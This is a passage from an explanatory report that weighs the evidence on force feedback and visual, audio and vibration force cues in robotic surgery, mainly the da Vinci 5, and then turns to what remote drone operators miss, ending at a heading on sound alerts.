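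The order in which the surgeons used the settings could explain some of the improvement. The study's methods don't mention randomising or balancing that order. If the surgeons began with the feedback off, they had more practice by the time they turned it on and would have improved somewhat without it. Bergholz and colleagues would probably have excluded the study for this reason. The surgeons could also feel when the feedback was on, so those who expected it to make them gentler may have taken more care. Experiments on touch feedback can rarely avoid this problem.

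Experts also have less room to improve. Kneuertz and colleagues cite a simulation study in which experts stitched with lower average and maximum forces than novices and intermediate surgeons. In *Evaluating the benefit of contact-force feedback in robotic surgery*, nine junior and eleven senior surgeons tried to apply exactly 3 N with the Saroa robot. Feedback made both groups more accurate, but the juniors improved more.

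Not all surgeons who operate with force feedback find it useful. Erstad, Fazal and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users*, interviewed 23 American surgeons who had each done at least ten operations with the da Vinci 5. Medium- and high-volume surgeons had more trouble getting practical value from force feedback than low-volume surgeons did. They thought it was useful for training others but not directly applicable to their own work.

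This conflicts less with the laboratory results than it seems to. Erstad and colleagues classed anyone with up to 500 lifetime robotic operations as low-volume, their lowest category, and many of the "experienced" surgeons in the laboratory study could have fallen into it. The interviews also recorded what surgeons valued, while the laboratory study measured how hard they pulled. A surgeon might pull more gently without noticing any benefit, or might feel the force clearly and not know how to respond. A gynaecological oncologist told the interviewers that surgeons don't yet know how much force is safe.

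Intuitive's involvement is another possible explanation. The company funded the laboratory study and paid its participants, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper by Servais and colleagues. Such ties are common in the field. *Challenges of Robot‐Assisted Surgery in Reconstructive Microsurgery* found that 11 of the 30 studies it reviewed disclosed a conflict of interest with the robot's manufacturer. But Erstad and colleagues still reported busy surgeons' doubts, even though their group also included Intuitive employees and recruited from the company's list of surgeons. Company involvement may have made the benefits look larger, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

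Experts probably gain less than beginners on average, as the 2008 experiment with a visual display also suggested. But the meta-analysis is only weak evidence that experts gain nothing from a good force sensor and motors when holding or pulling tissue.

### Forces in real operations

The da Vinci 5's instruments record force even when the feedback is off, so researchers can also compare force with and without it in patients. Kneuertz and colleagues analysed 444 chest operations by 73 American surgeons, who had typically done almost 600 robotic operations. The median force was 1.79 N with the feedback off, 1.67 N on low, 1.45 N on medium and 1.32 N on high, a fall of 26% from off to high. This is some evidence that experienced surgeons do respond to the feedback.

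However, the surgeons chose the settings themselves. Those who chose high sensitivity may be gentler anyway, or may have chosen it for delicate work. *A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (2025) reports on 68 operations to remove part or all of the colon. The average force was 2.40 N in complex cases and 1.83 N in simpler ones, a gap of 0.57 N. The gap between feedback settings was smaller, at 0.31 N (from 1.85 N to 1.54 N on high), and chance could explain it (p = 0.065). If surgeons tend to choose different settings for difficult cases, an apparent effect of feedback could be an effect of difficulty.

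A small series by Tamura, Fujimoto and Nagasawa suggests that the low feedback setting may reduce force only slightly. One surgeon performed ten bowel cancer operations, and the average force was 2.70 N with feedback off, 2.60 N on low, 1.68 N on medium and 1.40 N on high. The low setting reduced force by about 4% in this series and 7% in the chest operations.

*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) reports the largest reduction in force. It covers 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert surgeon in Japan. The median peak force on the forceps used to pull tissue taut for dissection was 36 N with the feedback off, 19 N on low and 10 N on medium. The surgeon avoided the high setting because the push on the hand felt too strong for smooth traction. The paper describes the feedback as a "safety brake" against accidental hard pulls.

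The data don't establish that feedback lowered the peak force. The operations with the feedback off were the surgeon's first three on the new robot, so any improvement with practice would look like an effect of feedback. The instrument was also in use for longer in those operations, about 4,900 seconds each compared with about 1,500 on the medium setting, and a longer recording has more chances to include a very hard pull. Suppose that very hard pulls occur at random once every 5,000 seconds on average, whatever the setting. A 4,900-second recording would have a 62% chance of containing at least one, compared with 26% for a 1,500-second recording. The typical peak would then be much lower on medium even if the feedback had no effect.

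The peaks may not have been pulls on tissue. Tamura and colleagues traced the brief peaks in their own recordings mainly to instruments interfering with each other. The laboratory study also recorded maximum forces above 6.5 N, so the sensors evidently produce readings that high. But those readings may be less reliable, since Kneuertz and colleagues say the system doesn't quantify force above that level.

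Average force depends less on the length of a recording than peak force does. In the study by Nishi and colleagues, average force on the forceps fell only from 2.53 N to 2.13 N, a difference that could be due to chance. There was a clearer fall, from 3.07 N to 2.03 N, on a second instrument, which held tissue steadily out of the way. This second result is more convincing than the change in peak force, but the problem of the first three operations remains.

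### Why lower force might not mean less injury

Ohio State University's medical centre, which took part in the clearance trial, says on its website that it expects the da Vinci 5 to reduce tissue damage by 43%. It had earlier given 43% as the reduction in force in preclinical tests. A 43% reduction in force would mean a 43% reduction in damage only if damage rises in proportion to force, and there is little reason to think it does.

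Whether a reduction in force prevents injury depends on which forces fell, when, and for how long. Tissue often tolerates force up to some limit and then tears. If a vessel tears at 8 N, lowering the average force from 1.8 N to 1.3 N won't prevent a tear unless the highest pulls fall too. Lowering the highest pull from 9 N to 7 N would prevent the tear, but lowering it from 36 N to 10 N would not. Steady traction can cause damage differently, because a moderate pull that lasts for many minutes may cut off blood supply.

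Damage also depends on the area that carries the load:

pressure = force ÷ contact area

The da Vinci 5 measures the force at the instrument tip but not the area it acts on, so two operations with identical force readings could injure tissue to very different degrees. A force of 2 N spread over 20 mm² gives a pressure of 0.1 N/mm², while the same force through a 2 mm² instrument edge gives 1 N/mm².

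The readings also leave out grip force, so they can't be compared with the 2 N figure that Kneuertz and colleagues cite. That figure comes from an experiment on beagles, in which grasping forces above 2 N damaged the lung and liver more than other organs. Kneuertz and colleagues note that average forces in their own data stayed below 2 N on the medium and high settings, but a surgeon could crush a lung while pulling on it gently, and the recorded force would still be low.

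Nobody has yet established safe limits for the readings. *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, a report on two prostate operations, cautions that its measurements have no validated thresholds and that none of its metrics has been shown to reflect surgical quality.

Too little force can also cause harm, because a surgeon who becomes too cautious may leave a stitch loose. The vaginal bleeding in the da Vinci 5's clearance study is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although looser stitches are only one possible explanation. A trial that counted only torn tissue and broken threads would miss such a problem.

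### What patients' results show so far

Few studies have compared patients' recovery at different feedback settings. In *A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback*, neither the time until the bowel worked again nor the length of the hospital stay differed significantly between settings. *Pilot study suggests robotic force feedback may reduce tissue trauma* (Moura, 2025) reports that a single experienced surgeon performed all 68 operations. On average, patients' bowels recovered in 0.8 days and they went home after 1.4 days, which left little room for improvement. The study therefore gives no evidence that feedback helps patients, but a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

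UroToday's *AUA 2026* (2026) reports on the first 62 prostate removals that one high-volume surgeon performed with the da Vinci 5, between June and October 2025. Six weeks after surgery, 68% of the patients were continent, which the team defined as needing at most one pad a day. There were no major complications during surgery, and 23% of patients had cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether feedback affected any of these figures. Neeraja Tillu, who presented the results, said the feedback seemed to have improved the team's technique and that they usually used the low setting. That setting made little difference to force in the chest and bowel operations.

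Comparisons with older robots can't isolate the effect of force feedback if the newer robot differs in other ways. Surgical Robotics Technology lists a 2026 conference poster that compares outcomes of rectal operations on the da Vinci 5 and the previous model, the Xi. The da Vinci 5 also has better images and a redesigned console, so even a large improvement in outcomes could have come from those changes.

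*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the chest surgery literature up to May 2026. It concludes that successive da Vinci models have clearly improved the surgeon's tools and working conditions, but that the evidence for better patient outcomes is "less robust".

### Why injury reports can't isolate missing touch

Surgeons have used robots without force feedback for more than two decades, so records of past injuries might show how much harm the missing touch has caused. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. The most common malfunctions were burnt or broken pieces of instrument falling into the patient (14.7% of reports), electrical arcing (10.5%)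 and unintended movements of instruments (8.6%).

Missing touch isn't among the main categories they list, but it may still have caused harm. A robot that passes no force to the surgeon's hand is working as its designers intended, so there is no malfunction to report. If a surgeon tears a vessel, the report may describe bleeding or a difficult dissection. The surgeon can't say whether feeling the pull would have prevented the tear, and may not know they pulled too hard.

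Researchers occasionally blame an injury on missing touch. *Challenges of Robot‐Assisted Surgery in Reconstructive Microsurgery* describes a study in which researchers attributed damage to the lining of a blood vessel to the lack of haptic feedback. That explanation is plausible for one injury, but surgeons also damage vessels when they operate by hand. To estimate how many injuries missing touch causes, researchers need to know how many would have happened with touch restored.

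Comparing injury reports before and after the da Vinci 5 wouldn't provide that number either. Alemzadeh and colleagues found about 106 injuries, deaths and switches to another surgical method per 100,000 procedures in specialties that used robots extensively, such as gynaecology and urology, and about 233 in more complex fields, such as heart and chest surgery. If hospitals used their newest robots for more complex operations, reported injuries could rise even if force feedback prevented some injuries. Hospitals might also report problems with a new machine more readily than problems with a familiar one.

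### What a trial would have to measure

A convincing trial would use the same robot and instruments for every patient and randomly turn the feedback on or off, to separate the effect of touch from the newer robot's other improvements. It should randomize after the surgeon has decided to operate, because feedback may change which cases surgeons accept. A bariatric surgeon told Erstad and colleagues that he now repairs large hiatal hernias with the robot, something he had avoided for fear of damaging tissue. If other surgeons do the same, a hospital's complication rate could stay level or rise even while feedback made each operation safer.

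The trial would need to record injuries that force could plausibly cause: tears and bleeding during the operation, broken stitches, leaks from rejoined bowel and, in chest surgery, air leaks from the lung. It would also need to follow patients long enough to find stitches that came loose later. The people judging complications shouldn't know whether the feedback was on. Force readings from both groups would help explain a result but can't replace the outcomes, since difficult operations tend to involve both more force and more complications.

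Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of patients normally had a relevant complication and feedback reduced that to 7.5%, researchers would need about 2,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer complications would require far more patients. Hagen and colleagues surveyed experts, who recalled one complication from missing touch in 2,350 procedures. If that were the true rate and feedback prevented every such complication, a trial would need about 18,000 patients in each group.

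Surgeons may also learn from the feedback to judge force better by sight, and so operate more gently even when it is off. That would help patients but shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers could avoid this by assigning each surgeon to one condition for the whole trial, though they would then need many surgeons to balance out differences in skill.

The studies now under way meet only some of these requirements. Intuitive's *A Study to Understand the Utility of the Force Feedback Instruments*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is meant to follow 200 patients, but surgeons use force-feedback instruments on all of them. It was due to finish in August 2026, according to AI Analytics' page of the same title. Ohio State is following more than 250 chest surgery patients to see how feedback relates to recovery and complications. At the Mayo Clinic, *A Study Of Haptic Feedback In Colorectal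 Robotic Surgery* measures how often a senior surgeon has to step in while a trainee operates, which helps show whether feedback makes trainees safer to supervise.

A trial at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul comes closest to what is needed. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Force Feedback in the dV5 Robotic Surgical System* describes a plan for an expert and a trainee to perform 30 prostate removals each, with force feedback randomly turned on or off for each patient. The main measures are average pulling force and the distance the instruments travel during one step of the operation. Secondary measures include complications, blood loss, and patients' urinary and sexual function. Syfrah (2025) lists the trial as starting in January 2026, with the last main measurements expected in June 2026 and follow-up until December 2027. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.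 With 60 patients and two surgeons, the trial could show whether feedback changes how hard these surgeons pull, but it is too small to detect a modest change in complications.

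## How well visual force cues and other substitutes perform

A robot that measures force can convey it to the surgeon without pushing on the surgeon's hand. Engineers have shown the measurement as a bar, colour, arrow or dial, and have turned it into tones and vibrations. Bergholz and colleagues left displays and tones out of their meta-analysis, so the evidence on those comes from other, mostly small experiments.

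### What each design keeps and loses

A force has a size, a direction and a location, and it changes over time. Fingers holding a thread sense all of this at once, but each substitute conveys only part of it.

| Design | Size | Direction | Location | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | Continuous, up to the end of the scale | Lost | Lost, unless each instrument has its own bar | Continuous, but only for someone looking at it |
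| Three-colour scale | One of three ranges | Lost | Lost, as with a bar | Changes only when force crosses a threshold |
| Arrow on the video | Length of the arrow, hard to read exactly | Kept, except along the line of sight | Kept, if the arrow starts at the instrument tip | Continuous, and close to where the surgeon is looking |
| Dial | Continuous, up to the end of the scale | Lost | Lost, as with a bar | Continuous, but only for someone looking at it |
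| Tone | Above or below a threshold, or roughly by pitch | Lost | Lost | Immediate, wherever the surgeon is looking |
| Vibration | Roughly, by strength or spacing of pulses | Usually lost | At most, which hand | Immediate, wherever the surgeon is looking |

A *visual force cue* is any visual display of measured force. *How does the modality of delivering force feedback influence the performance* (Oppici, Grütters and colleagues, 2022), a review of force feedback for stitching, describes a bar that Currie and colleagues used for simulated heart-valve repair. The bar appeared in a head-mounted display and changed size and colour with force: green below 4 N, yellow from 4 to 6 N and red above 6 N. Other designs use only the colours. A patch of red is probably easier to notice from the corner of the eye than a longer bar, but colours alone don't show changes within a range. Pulls of 4.1 N and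 5.9 N both appear yellow, while a pull of 3.9 N appears green.

An arrow drawn over the video, which Horeman and colleagues tried in keyhole training, also shows which way the instrument is pulling. Like the video itself, the arrow loses depth on a flat screen, so it looks shorter when the pull points towards or away from the camera. A designer can avoid this by drawing the arrow in three dimensions or printing the force as a number beside it.

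Colour could also show where tissue is under strain. Laga Boul-Atarass and colleagues describe a stitching simulator that calculates the stress in its model tissue as the trainee works and gives colour feedback based on the result. The simulator can do this because it has a complete model of the tissue. In a patient, a sensor at the instrument tip measures only the total force there, not how that force spreads through the tissue.

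Some audio cues play a single tone when force reaches a set level, while others rise in pitch as the force grows. In a training study by Al Fayyadh and colleagues, students tying off a model blood vessel heard nothing below 0.3 N, a rising pitch from 0.3 to 0.6 N, and a loud, high tone above 0.6 N. A vibrating device on the hand can also show increasing force by buzzing harder or sending its pulses closer together.

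### Tying knots with a cue

Stitching suits these cues because the surgeon wants a particular tension, high enough to hold the knot but too low to break the thread. *Effect of sensory substitution on suture-manipulation forces for robotic surgical systems* (Kitagawa, Dokko and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a cue could bring a robot's knots closer to hand-tied ones. Five heart surgeons with about an hour's experience of robotic surgery tied the first throw of a knot by hand while load cells attached to the thread measured the tension. They then used a da Vinci robot with no cue, with a bar, with a single tone that sounded when the tension reached the hand-tied level, and with both. Under every condition, they tied five throws in each of six kinds of thread.

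All three kinds of cue brought the tension closer to that of the hand ties. The researchers also measured consistency using the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

A surgeon whose pulls averaged 1.5 N with a standard deviation of 0.3 N would have a coefficient of variation of 20%. With the bar, with or without the tone, surgeons pulled more consistently through the robot than by hand. With the tone alone, they were generally at least as consistent as by hand.

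A substitute can therefore outperform natural touch on at least one measure, possibly because a surgeon can aim for the same height on a bar every time, while a surgeon tying by hand relies on remembering how hard to pull. But consistency helps only if the target is right. Kitagawa and colleagues took hand-tied tension as the ideal, which is reasonable for experienced heart surgeons, but matching it doesn't prove that the knots were better. Their surgeons were also new to the robot, and beginners may benefit most from a substitute.

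Three years later, some of the same researchers tested that possibility in *Effects of visual force feedback on robot-assisted surgical task performance*. Carol Reiley and colleagues fitted a da Vinci with force-sensing instrument tips and overlaid the readings on the surgeon's video. Using fine silk thread, ten surgeons each tied 10 knots with the display and 10 without it. The six who had no significant experience with the robot broke fewer threads, reached lower peak forces and varied their force less when they had the display. The four experienced surgeons showed no difference on any measure.

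Neither group tied more loose knots with the display. This suggests that when the six beginners broke fewer threads, it wasn't because they pulled too gently, which should have left more of their knots loose. Neither group took longer either, so reading the display apparently didn't slow them down, at least in a short task with nothing else to watch.

The result for experienced surgeons is less certain because it comes from four people and 80 knots. If they had broken 4 of 40 threads without the display and 1 of 40 with it, a 75% reduction, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Reiley and colleagues could therefore have missed a useful effect of this size, though their result agrees with the low estimate for experts that Bergholz and colleagues found for feedback people can feel.

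### Displays compared with force feedback

Talasaz and colleagues compared force feedback, in which motors push the hand, with a three-colour display. They ran two experiments on a robotic simulator, one with 7 people and one with 16, mostly novices. Participants tightened the second throw of a knot and, in the larger experiment, also pushed a needle through simulated tissue. Each participant worked with the display, with force feedback and with neither, five times each in random order.

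Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Microsurgery Robots* that a visual display of force led to better knots and a more consistent pull, while force feedback reduced stress on the tissue and accidental hits with the instruments.

This may be because surgeons know when they are about to tighten a knot, so they can check the display at the right moment and stop at the right colour. They don't expect to bump into tissue, so they have no reason to be looking at the display when it happens. Motors push back at once, wherever the surgeon is looking. If this explanation is right, a display works best for a danger the surgeon already has in mind.

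The heart-valve experiment by Currie and colleagues had a more thorough design but measured less. Three surgeons with over 500 robotic heart operations each and nine novices pulled a suture through a pig's valve and tightened the knot. They tried eight conditions in random order: no feedback, the coloured bar, force feedback at half, equal or double the real force, and the bar combined with each of those three levels. This design could show whether a display adds anything when surgeons can feel the force. But the experiment measured only maximum force, so it can't show whether either kind of feedback improves knots, steadies the pull or prevents accidental contact.

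Shaker and Erden (2026), in *An Experimental Modular Instrument With a Haptic Feedback Framework for Robotic Surgery*, found that haptic feedback improved success, accuracy and efficiency in a force-control task compared with "visual-only" feedback. "Visual-only" could mean an ordinary camera image with no force display, in which case the result shows only that touch helps people who would otherwise have to judge force by eye.

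### Why the comparisons settle little

Reviewers disagree about how much these experiments prove. Hadi Hosseinabadi (2021), in *Force Sensing in Robot-assisted Keyhole Endoscopy*, reports that visual methods are generally the most effective way to convey force. Oppici and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knows whether the choice of method matters during stitching. They searched for experiments that compared at least two methods and found nine, including those by the teams of Kitagawa, Talasaz and Currie. The median number of participants was eight. Seven of the nine experiments had a high risk of bias, and the other two raised some concerns about bias.

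The nine experiments reported their results too differently to average, so Oppici and colleagues counted which kind of feedback worked better in each. Visual feedback was better in all three comparisons of force control, while touch or sound was better in all three comparisons of stitching quality and efficiency. Results for reducing force were mixed.

Even a unanimous count of three is weak evidence. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a particular side winning all three would be

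½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125

which matches the p-value of 0.13 that Oppici and colleagues report. With only three comparisons, no possible outcome could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. They would have needed at least five in a row on this test, or six on the stricter version that allows for either side winning.

The count also leaves out the most useful detail in the experiments by Talasaz and colleagues. Oppici and colleagues counted an experiment in favor of one kind of feedback if that feedback did better on at least 70% of the outcomes in a category. The stitching outcomes in the Talasaz experiments were knot quality, the force of collisions, the number of accidental hits and the total time. If force feedback did better on the last three, the experiment would count in its favor, at 75%, even if the display produced better knots. A surgeon who mainly worries about leaking knots could then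 draw the wrong conclusion from the count.

The experiments also often compared different information as well as different senses. In the experiment by Kitagawa and colleagues, the bar showed the force throughout the pull, while the tone sounded only when the force reached the target. If surgeons did better with the bar, the extra information may have helped them, and a tone that rose continuously might have worked equally well. Oppici and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that displays can show the current force, whereas tones and vibrations mostly signal when to stop.

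Howard and Szewczyk came closer to a fair comparison in *Assisting control of forces in laparoscopy using tactile and visual sensory substitution*. Sixteen novices used keyhole instruments to pull a wire to a set force and hold it there, guided by a visual bar, four kinds of vibration or combinations of these. All the signals followed the force continuously. The best signal reduced the error in reaching the target by up to 86%, and feedback cut the drift away from the target over 20 seconds by more than 68%. The bar performed best, although pulsed vibration was promising. Drift matters in surgery because an assistant or a robotic arm often holds tissue aside for many minutes, and people evidently have trouble keeping a force constant without help. But the novices only had to match a force. They had no bleeding to control or anatomy to identify, so they could watch the bar the whole time.

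Al Fayyadh and colleagues ran the largest of the nine experiments, and the only one to test learning. They randomly assigned 69 medical students to practise with immediate or delayed sound, immediate or delayed visual feedback, or no feedback, and then tested everyone without feedback. Oppici and colleagues counted the stitching result in favour of sound. They also warn that people can come to depend on feedback, steering by the added signal instead of by what they can see and feel, and lose the improvement when the signal disappears. Dependence matters less if the signal is always available, but on the da Vinci 5 it isn't, because many of the instruments have no force sensor.

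### Keeping the display out of the way

A display that improves force control could still cause harm by covering the tissue or distracting the surgeon. *Sensory substitution for force feedback recovery* (Avilés Rivero, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2018) examined how to show force so that surgeons understand it quickly without losing sight of the operation. Of the 28 surgeons in the study, 96% accepted visual feedback. The team concluded that a display is easy to interpret only if it fits the way surgeons already think about force.

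People can like a display that doesn't change what they do, so acceptance doesn't show that a display improves performance. The advice about fit is still useful, because surgeons think about whether a thread will hold or a bowel wall will tear, and rarely about force in newtons. A bar that marks the breaking point of the thread in use would match that thinking better than a number.

*Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) tested a force cue placed inside the working view, in a task outside surgery. Seventeen people steered a robot that behaves as if a spring connected it to a target position. When something blocks the robot, the target moves ahead, which stretches the imaginary spring and increases the force. Users normally can't see the target, so the researchers drew it on the image. The gap between the target and the robot then showed the size and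 direction of the pull at the place where it acted.

With this cue, people lifted objects 24% faster, but they were no faster at sliding them. The researchers suggest that the cue helps with lifting because lifting depends on regulating force. They measured only time, so the results don't establish whether people pressed more gently. They recommend making the overlay smaller or more transparent because it can block the view. This is a problem in surgery because the best place to show the force is next to the instrument tip, where the surgeon also most needs to see the tissue.

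Force feedback delivered to the skin doesn't obscure the image. In *Wrist-Squeezing Force Feedback Improves Accuracy and Speed in Robotic Surgery Training* (2022), a band tightened around the wrist as the instruments pressed harder. Trainees who wore it applied 0.67 N less force than a control group. After twelve repetitions they were no faster or slower than the control group, although the researchers had expected the feedback to slow them down.

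Vibration gave a less encouraging result in a larger test, *Can you feel the force just right?* (2024). Its 57 participants moved small objects between pegs under four feedback conditions, and peak force didn't differ significantly overall. The students' peak force was lower in one condition (1.49 N) than in another (1.80 N), but the 15 surgeons showed no clear difference. The task takes little force, averaging below 0.5 N, so there may have been little excess for a warning to prevent.

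### The force gauge on the da Vinci 5

Visual force cues have now reached a commercial surgical robot. Intuitive (2025) announced the Force Gauge in September 2025 as a software update for the da Vinci 5. The dial shows the force at the tip of a force-feedback instrument. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces Real-Time Surgical Insights for da Vinci 5* gives its range as 0 to 6.5 N.

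The dial works only with an instrument that has a force sensor. Surgeons who heed the bleeding warning about the force-feedback needle driver, and stitch with an ordinary one when they remove a uterus or fibroids, lose both the force feedback in their hands and the dial reading, which might have been useful there.

The sensors are calibrated from 0.6 to 6.5 N, according to *Feasibility of intraoperative force quantification during robotic paraesophageal hernia repair* (Rabinovich, Carroll and colleagues, 2026). Above that upper limit, part of the load may bypass the sensor, so a reading of 6.5 N or more gives only the minimum force applied. In the study's nine hernia operations, the peak force reached the limit in nearly every case during three of the four stages analysed. These peaks were brief, and average forces were between about 1.7 and 3.6 N.

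Peaks can be much higher in rectal surgery, where Nishi and colleagues reported medians of about 10 to 45 N, depending on the instrument and setting. All of these exceed the gauge's range, so the needle would probably sit at the end of its scale whether the pull was 7 N or 45 N. The dial could then show that the force is high but not how high, and a surgeon who eased off from 30 to 15 N would see no change. This is an inference from the published range, and nobody appears to have tested how surgeons respond to the dial at its limit.

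How much the ceiling matters depends on how often surgeons reach it, and the estimates differ enormously. In *First Japanese Experience of Robotic-Assisted Low Anterior Resection*, a report on one rectal operation, two instruments exceeded 6.5 N for 4.3% to 6.4% of the time they were applying force, or roughly three to four minutes per hour. In the chest operations that Kneuertz and colleagues analysed, the figure was 0.0022% even with the feedback off, or less than a tenth of a second per hour. Surgeons pull harder on the rectum than on the lung, but such a large gap suggests the two teams may also have calculated the time differently.

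The da Vinci 5's calibrated range begins at 0.6 N, and that lower limit matters for delicate work. Al Fayyadh and colleagues set their loudest alarm at the same force, so a surgeon tying off a vessel fragile enough to need that alarm couldn't rely on the dial for an early warning.

The clearance documents don't show whether the gauge makes surgeons gentler. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 July as a change to existing software. The summary lists software testing and a human-factors evaluation, which checks whether people can use a device safely, but no results from patients. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the gauge on its own. To test it, researchers would have to switch off the push on the surgeon's hand and compare operations with the gauge visible and hidden. Studies of the da Vinci 5's force feedback don't isolate the gauge's effect, because the push on the hand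 could account for any improvement.

*International Telepresence‐Assisted Robotic Colorectal Surgery Using the da Vinci 5 System* (Minagawa, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) is a case report of a bowel cancer operation in Saitama, Japan. A senior surgeon in Daegu, South Korea, advised the operating surgeon for 40 minutes, using an ordinary computer with live video and sound but no hand controls. When the gauge showed strong traction, the senior surgeon told the operating surgeon to relax the pull, grip the tissue elsewhere and change direction. The operation finished without complications and with about 5 mL of blood loss.

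That mentor had only the image to go by, and so probably needed the gauge more than a surgeon at the console would. Minagawa and colleagues add that the image is a poorer guide in obese patients, whose thick tissue requires stronger traction. The experts in the 2008 experiment were all steering the robot, so their results don't show whether expert supervisors benefit from a display. The Japanese case doesn't show this either, because nobody knows what the mentor would have advised without the gauge. One of the researchers had also received lecture fees from Intuitive.

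### When a substitute works

A substitute needs a sensor that measures what causes the harm. In at least six of the nine experiments that Oppici and colleagues reviewed, the sensor was attached to the thread or built into the practice model. Surgeons can't put a sensor underneath a patient's bowel, so those experiments tested displays with better measurements than a real operation usually allows. Because the da Vinci 5 doesn't measure grip, no dial can warn a surgeon using it about crushed tissue.

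The surgeon also needs to know what range of force is safe. *Advances in Bio-Tactile Sensors for Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes a system by Balicki and colleagues for peeling membranes off the retina, which can tear at forces above 7 millinewtons, about the weight of 0.7 grams. The system beeps slowly between 1 and 3.5 millinewtons, faster as the force approaches 7, and at a constant high rate above 7. Wang and colleagues note that surgeons may not notice the tiny forces of microsurgery at all, so a tone like this can alert them to forces they would otherwise miss.

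A force range that is safe for one task can be dangerous in another. Al Fayyadh and colleagues treated 0.6 N as too much for their model vessel, while the displays used by Talasaz and colleagues and by Currie and colleagues stayed green up to 4 N. The fine silk thread that breaks at 2.37 N would snap while such a display was still green. Surgeons still lack safe force limits for most organs. Kitagawa and colleagues avoided the problem by basing their target force on knots that the same surgeons tied by hand. That approach could work for other tasks if people can do them well with their natural senses and researchers can measure them doing so.

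Even when the limit is known, delay or inattention can make a warning too late. Like the alarm for a silk thread, it has to start at or below

warning level = harmful force − measurement error − rate of increase × total delay

where the total delay runs from the moment the force changes to the moment the surgeon stops pulling. Suppose tissue tears at 5 N, the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 N and the pull is rising by 1 N per second. A surgeon who hears a tone and stops within 0.3 seconds needs the warning at 4.4 N.

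The remote mentor's system has a reported delay of about 1.45 seconds. If the mentor then takes 2 seconds to speak and get a response, the warning has to come when the force reaches about 1.3 N. Average forces in the bowel operations were higher than that, so the mentor would have to object almost constantly. If the pull rises by only 0.1 N per second, the warning can again wait until about 4.4 N. Remote advice can therefore correct a steady pull that is too strong, as it did in Saitama, but can't stop a sudden one.

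Inattention has the same effect as delay. A surgeon who glances at a dial every 3 seconds may see a change up to 3 seconds late, and with the same reaction time would need a warning at 1.4 N. A tone or vibration avoids this wait because it reaches a surgeon who is looking at the tissue, but surgeons may miss a tone in a noisy operating room. The mentor in Daegu could keep watching the gauge because someone else was operating, but had to rely on that person to act.

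## What remote supervisors of drones and driverless cars miss

The mentor in Daegu could watch and advise but couldn't move the instruments. Many people who supervise machines now work in a similar way, because the machine mostly steers itself and only occasionally needs help. People who supervise military drones and driverless taxis can miss much more than a surgeon at a console does.

### What people on board can feel and hear

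A pilot in a cockpit feels the aircraft drop or roll, the vibration of a rough engine and the jolt of a hard landing, and hears the engine's pitch change. A driver gets similar signals, and a bump under a wheel can reveal something that isn't visible through the windscreen. *Effect of Haptic Feedback on Pilot/Operator Performance During Flight Simulation* (2020) lists sound, vibration, motion and a view of the surroundings among the things a drone pilot on the ground doesn't get directly. Cameras restore part of the view, but a remote operator misses the other signals unless an engineer adds sensors and a way to present their readings.

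Draper and Ruff's *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control of Unmanned Air Vehicles* describes the ground station of the Predator, a US Air Force surveillance drone. One operator flies the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot, and another points its camera. They get almost all their information about the flight from screens showing maps, video and instrument readings. When the link runs through a satellite, the aircraft can take several seconds to respond to a command.

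In that station, the only sign of sudden turbulence was a shake in the video, which an operator could overlook or mistake for something else, such as a camera fault. Operators considered sudden turbulence a danger, especially for drones they had to land by hand. Changes in airspeed also give a clue, but Barron Associates calls such clues unreliable in a text published by Navy SBIR, a US Navy research programme for small businesses. The company makes software that detects turbulence, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

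### Alerting drone operators through the control stick

In 2000, Ruff, Draper and colleagues reported an attempt to convey turbulence by touch. Participants landed a simulated Predator drone, and in half of the trials the control stick jolted when turbulence began. The jolt matched the turbulence's direction and was larger when the turbulence was stronger. The video shook in every trial, so the jolt was an additional alert. The team also varied whether the turbulence was mild or severe, was horizontal or vertical, and began near the runway or far from it. Each participant flew all 16 combinations.

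The researchers compared ratings of participants' awareness of the situation, from 0 to 5, and of the landing's difficulty, from 1 to 7. The jolt raised awareness, but by less when mild turbulence began near the runway. Draper and Ruff suggest that operators were already more alert then because they expected to touch down.

However, participants found landing harder with the jolt, which they thought was useful but far too strong for real flights. The stick that delivered the jolt also steered the aircraft, so they had to counteract its movement while landing. Force feedback in surgery can cause the same problem, which a display avoids.

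The experiment can't show whether touch works better than an extra visual alert, because it didn't test one. A light that flashed when turbulence began might have raised awareness just as much. Draper and Ruff acknowledge this and describe a follow-up, still under way when they wrote, with a second alert that didn't use touch. The ratings also don't show whether anyone landed more safely. On a real satellite link, the jolt would arrive late, like the video, so it could make turbulence easier to notice but couldn't remove the delay.

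The same laboratory had more success with a visual aid for a different problem. The pilot often spots a target in a wide view and has to tell the camera operator, whose view is narrower, where to look. A line on the camera operator's screen pointing to the target cut the time to find it by almost half. Adding another sense is therefore not always the best way to make up for information a remote station lacks.

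Touch feedback may work better when it doesn't move the controls. *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people guided a simulated swarm of drones while vibrating vests and sleeves signaled changes in the formation. The vibration helped them keep the formation and know where the other drones were, without making the work feel more demanding. It helped them only modestly in finding the gates they had to fly through.

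### Sound alerts for several drones

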